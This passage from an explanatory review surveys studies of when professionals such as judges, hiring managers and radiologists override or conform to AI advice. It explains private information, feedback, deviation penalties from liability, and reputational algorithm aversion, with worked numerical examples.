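Counted as in the 1,000-case example, harmful overrides outnumbered helpful ones by four per 100 hotel reviews, while helpful overrides outnumbered harmful ones by 17 per 100 bird images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a person may see at a glance that the AI has named the wrong bird, whereas a fake review may contain no visible sign that it is fake.

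Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found much the same pattern. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

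The second figure rests on a small number of results, which is a weakness of the update and also reflects how rarely the field measures how the AI would have done alone. More than nine in ten of the results only compare people who have AI with people who do not. An employer who makes the same comparison will usually see an improvement and may conclude that its staff and the AI work well together. The expert in the 1,000-case example would show such an improvement if she were right in, say, 750 cases without the AI, even though her overrides make the AI's results worse.

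The same caution applies to the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. The gain was measured against people working alone, so it could have come from people accepting more advice without judging it any better. People and AI together also performed better relative to the stronger of the two working alone when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

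Neither review is enough to predict what will happen in a particular workplace. Results varied greatly between experiments, and both reviews covered tasks that researchers chose to study, often with participants who had no professional stake in the answer.

### Judges, hiring managers and radiologists

Studies of professionals are rarer, and several have found that their overrides did not help. US judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often receive an algorithm's recommendation, which they are free to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined what happened when judges overrode these recommendations. The decisions came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

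Overrides of this kind are difficult to evaluate. Court records show whether a defendant released against the algorithm's advice returned for trial, but not whether one detained against its advice would have returned. Angelova and colleagues therefore developed quasi-experimental methods, which use naturally occurring variation in place of a controlled experiment, to measure accuracy despite the missing outcomes.

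*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The expert in the 1,000-case example also did worse than her AI, but she overrode wrong advice more often than right advice. The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A rule that banned overrides would prevent a lot of mistakes, but it would also stop these judges from improving decisions.

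*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 companies that hired low-skilled service workers. The companies introduced a computerised test that rated applicants as green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they knew something useful that the test had missed, their workers should have stayed longer. Employers care about more than how long workers stay, but retention matters a lot in jobs with high turnover.

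An experiment with professional radiologists helps to explain why professionals with useful knowledge may still override an AI badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. The history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they did not account for both being based on the same image. The fact-checkers in the 2026 experiment also gave the AI too little weight, so the problem is not confined to radiologists or older systems.

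### Where people caught the errors

Other evidence is more favourable to human judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer calls to a child-welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

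The result is more impressive because these workers had little to gain personally from asking a supervisor to overrule a computer. But the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault. It therefore shows that people can notice when a tool malfunctions, but not that they would make better decisions than a working one.

The clearest recent case of people and AI together beating either alone comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*, for which Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and decided on a final answer.

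| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| Answer of one of its two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, picked with perfect knowledge | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams scored higher than they would have by always picking the better of their two AI systems' answers, even though no real team could pick that well. This was possible because they sometimes had the right answer when both systems were wrong, and sometimes worked out a new one after reading the systems' output.

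The teams were more likely to miss help from an AI than to be misled by one. When their first answer was wrong and an AI had supplied the right one, they failed to switch 3.9% of the time. When their first answer was right and at least one AI was wrong, they abandoned it 1.7% of the time. These percentages are shares of different groups of questions, so they measure how likely each failure was when it could occur, not how many points the teams lost to each failure.

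Both rates are low partly because the players often recognized when they did not know the answer. In about half of all cases, a team had no first answer or little confidence in it, and then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. When teams were confident but wrong, they missed available help 16.9% of the time. Their worst results came when one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In these uncommon cases, they stuck with the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice, while weak teams tended to follow bad advice, so telling every team to trust the AI more would have helped some and hurt others.

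The tournaments also tested delegation in another part of the game, where an AI teammate could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, unless the team had muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates at some stage than they would have by leaving them on throughout. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Most came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

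The set-up favoured teamwork in ways that many jobs do not. The organisers had commissioned questions that exploited the different weaknesses of people and AI, so that each could make up for the other. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the current ones. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the best of them might have done about as well alone as the teams did with help. A stronger AI would also leave people fewer errors to correct, so the balance between helpful and harmful overrides could be closer to the expert's in the 1,000-case example.

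### Private information and feedback

For an override to improve on the AI, a person usually needs private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the AI's answer does not already reflect. That information must also be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose an AI reports no bleeding and is right nine times out of ten when it does so, which puts the odds at 9 to 1 against a bleed. The radiologist knows that the patient recently fell, which is information the AI did not have. Suppose also that a recent fall is three times as common among patients with a bleed as among those without one. The odds against a bleed are now 3 to 1, so she should still accept the AI's answer if both kinds of error are equally bad.

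An override would make sense only if the radiologist knew a fact that was more than nine times as common among patients with a bleed as among those without one. If the AI were right 99 times out of 100, the fact would have to be more than 99 times as common. So a doubt that justified overriding last year's system may be too weak to justify overriding a more accurate one this year, even though the radiologist's skill hasn't changed.

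This calculation works only if the fact is new to the AI. If her doubt comes from a shadow on the scan that the AI has already used, she will be counting the same evidence twice. This is one reason the radiologists in the 2023 experiment could benefit from a patient's history and still combine their own judgement badly with the AI's.

The hotline workers had especially useful private information. They could hear what the caller said and look into the family's records, and what they found might plainly contradict a score produced by a technical fault. When the quiz players' two AI systems disagreed, the players' final answer was right about nine times in ten if they chose between the systems using their own knowledge of the subject, but only about half the time if they went by the systems' confidence scores.

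Hiring managers had private information too, since they met the applicants, but their exceptions still led to worse results on average. Much of what an interview reveals may have little to do with how long someone will stay in the job. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence of a similar pattern among judges, in which the successful ones made more use of relevant private information and the others were more likely to overreact to striking events.

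People also need feedback to learn which of their doubts are worth acting on. The quiz players could see how their AI teammates performed as the game went on. When the two systems disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% during the study. A bail judge gets much less feedback, and what she gets is one-sided. She may hear about it if someone she releases fails to appear in court, but she never learns whether someone she detained would have appeared. A hiring manager likewise never learns how the applicants he turned down would have performed.

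Berger and colleagues examined whether feedback made a difference in the experiments from the 2024 review. Only 10 of the review's 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever did better alone (by 0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is tentative.

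The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The combination was ahead by 0.30 when people received both explanations and feedback, although this estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results. It was behind by 0.31 when they received explanations but no feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to believe. In the quiz, for example, players favoured explanations that contained quotations, although quotations were a weak sign that an answer was correct.

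None of the experiments in the 2024 review compared people who got feedback with similar people who did not, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. An employer could test this by telling half of its experts how each of their overrides turned out, where the outcome can be known, and comparing the two groups' balance of helpful and harmful overrides after a few months.

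## Expert conformity: why experts follow advice they doubt

Feedback can teach experts which of their doubts are worth acting on, but they may still follow an AI's advice against their best judgement because disagreeing could have bad consequences for them. This is called expert conformity. The California nurse who feared discipline if she wrongly overrode a sepsis alert described something close to this.

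### What if nobody could see the advice?

An expert may also accept advice because the AI is more likely to be right than she is, which is justified deference, or because she wrongly believes that it is, which is automation bias. A record of her decisions looks the same in each case, but a thought experiment can help tell the cases apart.

Suppose an AI flags a head scan for a bleed, and after the radiologist sees the flag, every record of it is erased. She remembers it, but her employer, the patient and the courts will never learn of it. If she would still report a bleed, she is acting on what she believes about the scan, but if she would now report the scan as clear, she had been agreeing with the AI because of the possible consequences for her of disagreeing.

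| Why she follows the flag | What she thinks of the scan | Would secrecy change her report? |
|---|---|---|
| Justified deference | Probably a bleed, because the AI is reliable on such scans, and it is | No |
| Automation bias | Probably a bleed, because she overrates the AI | No |
| Expert conformity | Probably clear, even allowing for the flag | Yes |

An expert's best judgement includes whatever she has learned from the AI. If she put the chance of a bleed at 2% before she saw the AI's flag and at 60% afterwards, she has changed her mind, and reporting a bleed isn't conformity. So researchers can't detect conformity just by comparing what experts do with and without an AI. They need to compare cases where the expert always knows the advice and only other people's knowledge of it varies.

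The test does not detect pressure that the expert puts on herself. A doctor may dread how she would feel if she ignored a warning that proved right, even if nobody else would ever know. Secrecy would also remove pressures to reject the advice, such as a wish to look competent by overruling the machine, so the test measures only the net effect of being observed.

### A doctor decides whether to order a test

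*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an expert who wants the best outcome but also faces a deviation penalty, which makes the same error worse for the expert when it goes against the AI's advice than when it agrees with it. The expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one. A doctor, for example, might choose between testing a patient for a disease (safe) and sending the patient home (risky).

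Let *t* be the loss from a needless test and *m* the loss from a missed disease. The doctor bears an extra loss *x* if she misses a disease that the AI flagged, and an extra loss *y* if she orders a needless test after the AI has cleared the patient. Correct decisions carry no loss.

| Error | Actual cost | Cost as the doctor feels it, AI flagged the patient | Cost as the doctor feels it, AI cleared the patient |
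|---|---|---|---|
| Needless test | *t* | *t* | *t* + *y* |
| Missed disease | *m* | *m* + *x* | *m* |

Suppose a missed disease causes 9 units of harm and a needless test causes 1. If a patient's risk of having the disease is *p*, sending the patient home causes 9*p* units of harm on average, and testing causes 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10%, so above that level testing causes less harm on average.

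Now suppose that missing a case the AI flagged adds 10 to the doctor's loss. Her expected loss from sending a flagged patient home is then 19*p*, while her expected loss from testing is still 1 − *p*, so she tests whenever the risk is above 5%. Suppose also that a needless test adds 1 to her loss when the AI has cleared the patient. Her expected loss from testing a cleared patient is then 2(1 − *p*), while her expected loss from sending the patient home is 9*p*, so she tests only if the risk is above 18%.

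| Situation | The doctor tests if the risk is above | With these costs |
|---|---|---|
| No deviation penalty | *t* / (*t* + *m*) | 1/10 = 10% |
| AI flagged the patient | *t* / (*t* + *m* + *x*) | 1/20 = 5% |
| AI cleared the patient | (*t* + *y*) / (*t* + *y* + *m*) | 2/11 ≈ 18% |

Risk here means the doctor's estimate after she has taken the AI's advice into account. A flag raises that estimate, which is a good reason to test more people. It also lowers the level of risk at which she orders a test, which makes her decisions worse.

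### Which patients lose

The penalty changes what happens only to patients with a risk between 5% and 18%. Patients with a lower risk go home and those with a higher risk get a test, whatever the AI recommends.

| Patient's risk | AI flagged the patient | AI cleared the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Goes home | Goes home |
| 5% to 10% | **Gets a test that does not pay** | Goes home |
| 10% to 18% | Gets a test | **Goes home, although a test would pay** |
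| Above 18% | Gets a test | Gets a test |

If the doctor sent home 1,000 flagged patients who each have a 7% risk, she would miss 70 cases, a total loss of 630 at 9 per missed case. Because of the penalty, she tests them all, and the 930 needless tests add up to a loss of 930 at 1 per test. The 70 patients with the disease benefit, but the healthy ones lose more in total.

Suppose the AI has cleared 1,000 patients who each have a 15% risk of disease. Testing them all would mean 850 needless tests, for a loss of 850. The doctor instead sends them home and misses 150 cases, for a loss of 1,350. The patients harmed are those whose disease she would have found by testing.

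McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty to be larger for risky decisions than for safe ones. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued for malpractice, though an insurer may object. A judge who jails someone against an algorithm's advice will probably never be proved wrong. In medicine, conformity should therefore lead more often to needless tests for patients the AI flags than to failures to test patients it clears.

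They also prove that advice can do more harm than good when it comes with a penalty. Suppose the doctor has 1,000 patients with an average risk of 7%, and an AI with little useful information flags half of them. The risk is 8% among those it flags and 6% among the rest. Without the AI, she would send everyone home, at a cost of 630. With the AI but no penalty, she would do the same, because both risks are below 10%. With the penalty, she would test the 500 flagged patients, 460 of them needlessly, and miss 30 cases among the others, for a total cost of 730.

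### Other sources of the penalty, and when it helps

A deviation penalty can come from the expert's own aversion to losses, as well as from a court or an employer. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can produce the same behaviour if the expert measures gains and losses from the AI's recommendation. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the doctor in the example tests flagged patients whose risk is above 5.3% and cleared patients whose risk is above 18%, almost the same thresholds as before. Legal reform would not remove this penalty, because it comes from how the expert weighs outcomes and not from liability.

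Some penalties apply to every override, including those that prove right. If the penalty for overriding a flag is 0.5, perhaps because the doctor has to fill in a form, she again tests patients whose chance of being ill is above 5%. If the penalty is more than 1, she tests every flagged patient, even those she is certain are healthy. A penalty for errors alone cannot have that effect, because she doesn't expect to be wrong about patients she is certain are healthy. The 1% target that naviHealth reportedly set for its care managers would penalize overrides whether or not they were right. But such penalties don't always stop people from overriding. The child-welfare hotline workers overrode faulty risk scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

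A penalty can also improve decisions. In the model, the expert interprets the AI's advice correctly and wants what the organisation wants. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if her priorities differ from the organisation's, a penalty may bring her decisions closer to what it wants. A penalty can also help when experts give AI too little weight, as the radiologists and fact-checkers in earlier experiments did. For example, a doctor who thinks a flagged patient has a 7% risk when the true figure is 12% should order a test, but does so only because of the penalty. The judges whose overrides were no better than random might also have made better decisions if they had faced a larger penalty for overriding.

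### How jurors treat a radiologist who overruled the AI

Mock jurors provide the most direct evidence that the penalty exists. In the earlier Brown University experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues also tested versions in which the AI had found the bleed or the radiologist had no AI. They did the same with a second case, in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The figures below come from a summary by 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

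| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had found the missed bleed than when the AI had missed it too. For a missed cancer, the difference was 15 points. Most of the increase was extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. Agreeing with the AI gave radiologists little protection, since those whose AI had made the same mistake did not do significantly better than those who had no AI (p = 0.33 for the bleed and 0.77 for the cancer).

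These results suggest a smaller shift than in the worked example. If the weight a doctor gives to a missed disease rose in proportion to her chance of losing the case, it would go from 9 to about 13 for the bleed and about 11 for the cancer. She would then test flagged patients above a risk of roughly 7% or 8%, compared with 10% without a penalty and 5% in the example. This assumes that patients are equally likely to sue whatever the AI found. A flag in the file could make a lawsuit more likely, which would increase the penalty.

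Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped radiologists, but the reductions in the table apply to those who had agreed with the AI. By itself, that information would make agreeing with the AI even safer and so increase the deviation penalty. The penalty would shrink only if jurors judging someone who overruled a flag knew how often the AI's flags are false. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts consider error rates important to know because false positives are almost inevitable and can temper the belief that AI is always right.

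Some of the extra blame may be fair, because a flag is a warning and a patient can reasonably expect the radiologist to take a second look. But the jurors read only about a flag that proved correct, without hearing about the many false ones that a radiologist dismisses. At the low alert threshold in the earlier head-scan example, 72% of flags were false. A radiologist who looked carefully and had good grounds for dismissing a flag could still face a jury that knows only that the AI was right this time.

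The March 2026 *Nature Health* experiment, which compared one reading of the scan with two, suggests that the penalty depends on how the radiologist works. The AI contradicted the radiologist in both versions, so the experiment did not measure the deviation penalty itself. But Penn State reported that nearly 75% of participants decided against the radiologist after a single reading, which is close to the 72.9% in the *NEJM AI* experiment. After two readings the figure was 53%, close to the *NEJM AI* result when the radiologist had no AI. If the comparison is fair, reading the scan twice removes most of the penalty for overruling a flag. However, the participants and case details differed, so a single experiment that included all of these conditions would be much better evidence.

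All of these cases involve an illness that a radiologist missed. They provide no evidence of a penalty for ordering a needless scan after an AI has reported that the patient is clear. The model's 18% threshold depends on that penalty.

### From the jury to the reading room

Mock jurors' opinions matter to patients only if doctors change their decisions, either because real courts reach similar verdicts or because doctors expect them to. So far, the opinions are better documented than any of these later steps. Bettelheim reports that few established precedents show how AI affects malpractice liability in fields like radiology, so real verdicts cannot yet confirm the mock jurors' judgments.

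*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a warning from Medical Protection, a British non-profit that supports doctors facing claims. It says that a doctor who rejects an AI's output could be accused of negligence if the output turns out to have been appropriate, and that a doctor who follows bad advice may become the obvious target for a claim. Doctors may therefore fear liability whatever they do, but this fear would push them towards agreeing with the AI only if rejecting its advice seemed riskier than following it.

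In November 2026, the American Medical Association decided to seek laws protecting physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA has an interest in reducing its members' liability, so its position is better evidence of doctors' fears than of their behaviour.

A small experiment that closely resembles the thought experiment comes closest to testing whether doctors change their decisions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide from each image whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, the radiologists believed they had help from an AI system, but the researchers had written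 its answers and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

| How often the radiologists made the error | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended no scan for a cancer the AI called "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Recommended a needless scan for a patient the AI called "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

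The radiologists went along with the AI's errors more often when they thought there would be a record, as expert conformity predicts. The difference was statistically significant for needless scans (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Around four-fifths of the increase in errors caused by the AI remained when the radiologists believed that its answers would not be kept, so most of the increase probably came from trusting the AI or looking less carefully.

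The results cover only five radiologists, since the researchers excluded one who did not fully believe the cover story and had not noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting results. The figures for missed cancers come from four X-rays. The experiment may also have understated conformity, because no patient could sue and the deleted results were not truly secret. An experimenter read each one aloud and then listened to the radiologist's decision.

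The rest of the chain is still conjecture. Bernstein is concerned that doctors will order more scans and examinations to protect themselves, raising costs and making patients anxious. That would fit the model, but nobody in these studies followed doctors at work to find out whether they order more tests for fear of being blamed for overruling an AI.

### Judges with something to lose

There is better evidence from outside medicine that professionals respond to the personal consequences of disagreeing. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation did not change, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect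 of the recommendation separately from the effect of the prediction.

Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation. Part of that rise may have come from a new requirement that judges consider the predictions, though Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, Albright finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although judges learned almost nothing new about them from the risk level.

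Albright argues that the recommendation changed judges' decisions by reducing their liability for mistakes. If a judge follows it and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. In another version of the abstract, Albright makes the more cautious claim that the recommendation changed "the cost of certain decisions". Judges might also have taken the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state was willing to accept, which would have changed their decisions even if they didn't fear blame.

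Even if Albright is right about blame, some judges may have wanted to release low-risk defendants all along but been afraid to. The recommendation would have let these judges act on their own judgement with less fear of blame, which is the opposite of expert conformity. The Kentucky study therefore supports the idea that recommendations can change how much blame judges risk when they make a decision, but it does not show that judges released people they thought they should detain.

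Elections come closer to varying who is watching the expert. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal shortly afterwards. Belief in the algorithm's accuracy is a poor explanation on its own, since it's hard to see why judges would think it more accurate for only a few weeks. The extra detentions also seem to have achieved little, since the rates at which defendants missed court or reoffended while awaiting trial did not change much.

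But judges may simply become tougher before elections. If so, they would detain more high-risk defendants whether or not an algorithm recommended it. To show that the recommendation mattered, researchers would have to compare defendants who looked equally dangerous to voters but received different recommendations from the algorithm.

### Conformity or automation bias?

Experienced doctors can follow bad advice even when they have no obvious reason to fear disagreeing with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

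| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI was wrong. The table does not show how much the AI reduced their accuracy, because that would require knowing how they would have done without it. It also does not show why they followed the AI. Dratsch and colleagues call it automation bias, but they did not measure what the radiologists privately thought of each mammogram or what consequences they expected from disagreeing. The smaller drop in accuracy among the most experienced could mean that they needed the AI's opinion less or that they were more confident contradicting it.

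Automation bias is the more natural explanation, since the experiment included no lawsuit, angry employer or other obvious penalty. If so, removing the deviation penalty would not have helped much. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Whether that would also increase the pressure to conform depends on which errors people must answer for. If the doctor in the worked example answers more strictly for every error, so that the two errors count for 2 and 18 instead of 1 and 9, she still tests above 10%. The stricter accountability gives her more reason to think carefully but no extra reason to agree with the AI.

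A more recent experiment also suggests that attention is part of the problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

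The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients the AI had flagged, compared with 21% when they had no AI. Fear of blame would not easily explain this increase. Mock jurors were hardest on radiologists who dismissed a correct flag, so readers worried about a lawsuit should have been especially reluctant to dismiss any flag.

The way the AI displayed its results may explain this. It marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so a reader could have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy patient whose mammogram the AI marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The researchers classed the AI's result as a false alarm, but the readers may have taken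 it as a fairly clear sign that nothing was wrong.

The most direct evidence that people follow advice they know is wrong comes from people who are not experts. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) ran four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small tasks online for pay, classified simple images. The participants could do this well on their own, yet substantial percentages of them followed an AI's wrong recommendations. A reasonable belief that the AI knew better does not easily explain this. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for part of the effect. That discomfort is a reason to conform, although people might feel it even if nobody were watching.

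The participants conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-life effects. This is encouraging for medicine, where mistakes can kill people. But a doctor's most serious cases are also the ones where she could face the worst consequences for wrongly overruling the AI, and crowd-workers sorting images have no comparable reason to be afraid.

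## Why experts reject AI that would help them

Fear of blame can make experts follow advice they doubt. But many of the judges, hiring managers and radiologists in earlier studies overrode an AI's advice, or gave it too little weight, when it was better than their own judgement. At least four things could explain this, and they call for different remedies.

| Why a doctor rejects good advice | Would she still reject it in secret? | What might change her mind |
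|---|---|---|
| She saw the AI make a mistake and stopped trusting it | Yes | Evidence of how often it is right |
| She knows something the AI does not | Yes | Learning that her information is weaker than she thinks |
| She wants to look skilled | No | A boss who does not judge her by how often she agrees |
| She fears a lawsuit if she follows it and it is wrong | No | Legal protection for reasonable reliance |

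### Distrust and private information

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion". Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Many economists now use the term for any reluctance to use a better algorithm, whatever the reason.

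Losing trust after a mistake can be reasonable. Suppose a radiologist thinks a new AI is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. If it gets the first case wrong, she should put the chance that it is the poor one at 80%, because a poor AI makes four times as many errors. But if it has already got 45 of 50 cases right, one more error should barely change her estimate. Distrust becomes a problem when she reacts to an error on the 51st case as strongly as she would have reacted to one on the first. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) as evidence that people can overreact to a single bad recommendation.

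In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Their forecasts improved because they used the model more. An employer could therefore give people some control without letting them do much damage. This is harder with a yes-or-no decision, because a radiologist cannot report a slightly smaller chance of bleeding when the hospital needs to know whether to give a drug.

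Rejecting advice because of private information is different, since it is the right policy when the information is strong enough. But Almog cites Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), who found that people struggle to recognise the value of such information and to update their beliefs on it. An expert may therefore sincerely believe that her private information justifies overriding the AI when it does not.

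### Overriding to look skilled

Experts can also reject advice they know is good. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who forecasts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether or not a company will run short of cash. The worker forms his own view, sees an algorithm's forecast and then reports his answer to his manager, who can also see the algorithm's forecast and later learns what happened. He knows whether he is skilled but she does not, and he wants her to believe he is because his future pay depends on her opinion of his skill.

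Suppose the algorithm is right 75% of the time, skilled workers are right 90% of the time and unskilled workers 60%, and half of the workers are skilled. A skilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm is right three times out of four, while an unskilled worker who disagrees is right only one time in three. Forecasts are therefore most accurate when skilled workers report their own view and unskilled workers follow the algorithm, in which case 82.5% of forecasts are right.

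This arrangement cannot last. If only skilled workers override the algorithm, any override proves that a worker is skilled, even if his forecast is wrong. Unskilled workers would then start overriding it too. But if unskilled workers always reported their own view, average accuracy would fall to 75%, no better than the algorithm alone. An override would also stop being a sign of skill, so the manager would judge workers only by whether they were right, and an unskilled worker would do better to follow the algorithm.

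Weitzner shows that the outcome lies between these extremes. With these figures, in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do, unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 66% of the cases where they disagree with it. The table shows how likely the manager thinks a worker is to be skilled, given what she has seen him do.

| What the manager sees | If unskilled workers always follow the algorithm | If they always follow their own view | In equilibrium |
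|---|---|---|---|
| Worker disagreed with the algorithm and was right | 100% | 60% | 69% |
| Worker disagreed and was wrong | 100% | 20% | 27% |
| Worker agreed and was right | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Worker agreed and was wrong | 9% | 20% | 14% |
| Average accuracy of forecasts | 82.5% | 75% | 77.5% |

The 69% comes from cases where the algorithm is wrong. Skilled workers correctly override it in 90% of these cases. Unskilled workers have the right view in 60% of them but act on that view only 66% of the time, so they correctly override the algorithm in about 40%. Since the two types are equally common, a worker who correctly overrides the algorithm has a 90 / (90 + 40), or 69%, chance of being skilled.

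An unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm then has nothing to gain by choosing one answer over the other. If he overrides it, he has a one-in-three chance of being right. The manager's belief that he is skilled will be 69% if he is right and 27% if he is wrong, which averages about 41%. If he follows it, he has a two-in-three chance of being right, and her belief will be 55% if he is right and 14% if he is wrong, which also averages about 41%.

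In this example, the algorithm could have raised accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, but workers' concern for their reputations eliminates about two-thirds of that gain. This concern can even make workers less accurate than the algorithm. Weitzner gives an example in which skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. The unskilled workers override the algorithm in nearly every disagreement, and forecasts are right only 58.5% of the time on average.

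A more accurate algorithm reduces the problem, because overriding it is more likely to be an embarrassing mistake. If the algorithm in the first example were right 85% of the time, unskilled workers would override it in about 46% of disagreements instead of 66%.

The model also reverses the deviation penalty, since the manager thinks better of a worker who was wrong after disagreeing with the algorithm (27%) than after agreeing with it (14%). A skilled worker usually overrides the algorithm when it is wrong, so a worker who went along with the error was probably unskilled.

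### How far the model applies

Weitzner notes that for the model to apply, the decisions must be important but not too frequent. If a worker makes hundreds of forecasts a year, his manager will soon know how accurate he is without having to infer it from his overrides. The model therefore fits a company treasurer who makes a few large forecasts better than a radiologist who reads many scans a day, unless nobody checks the radiologist's results.

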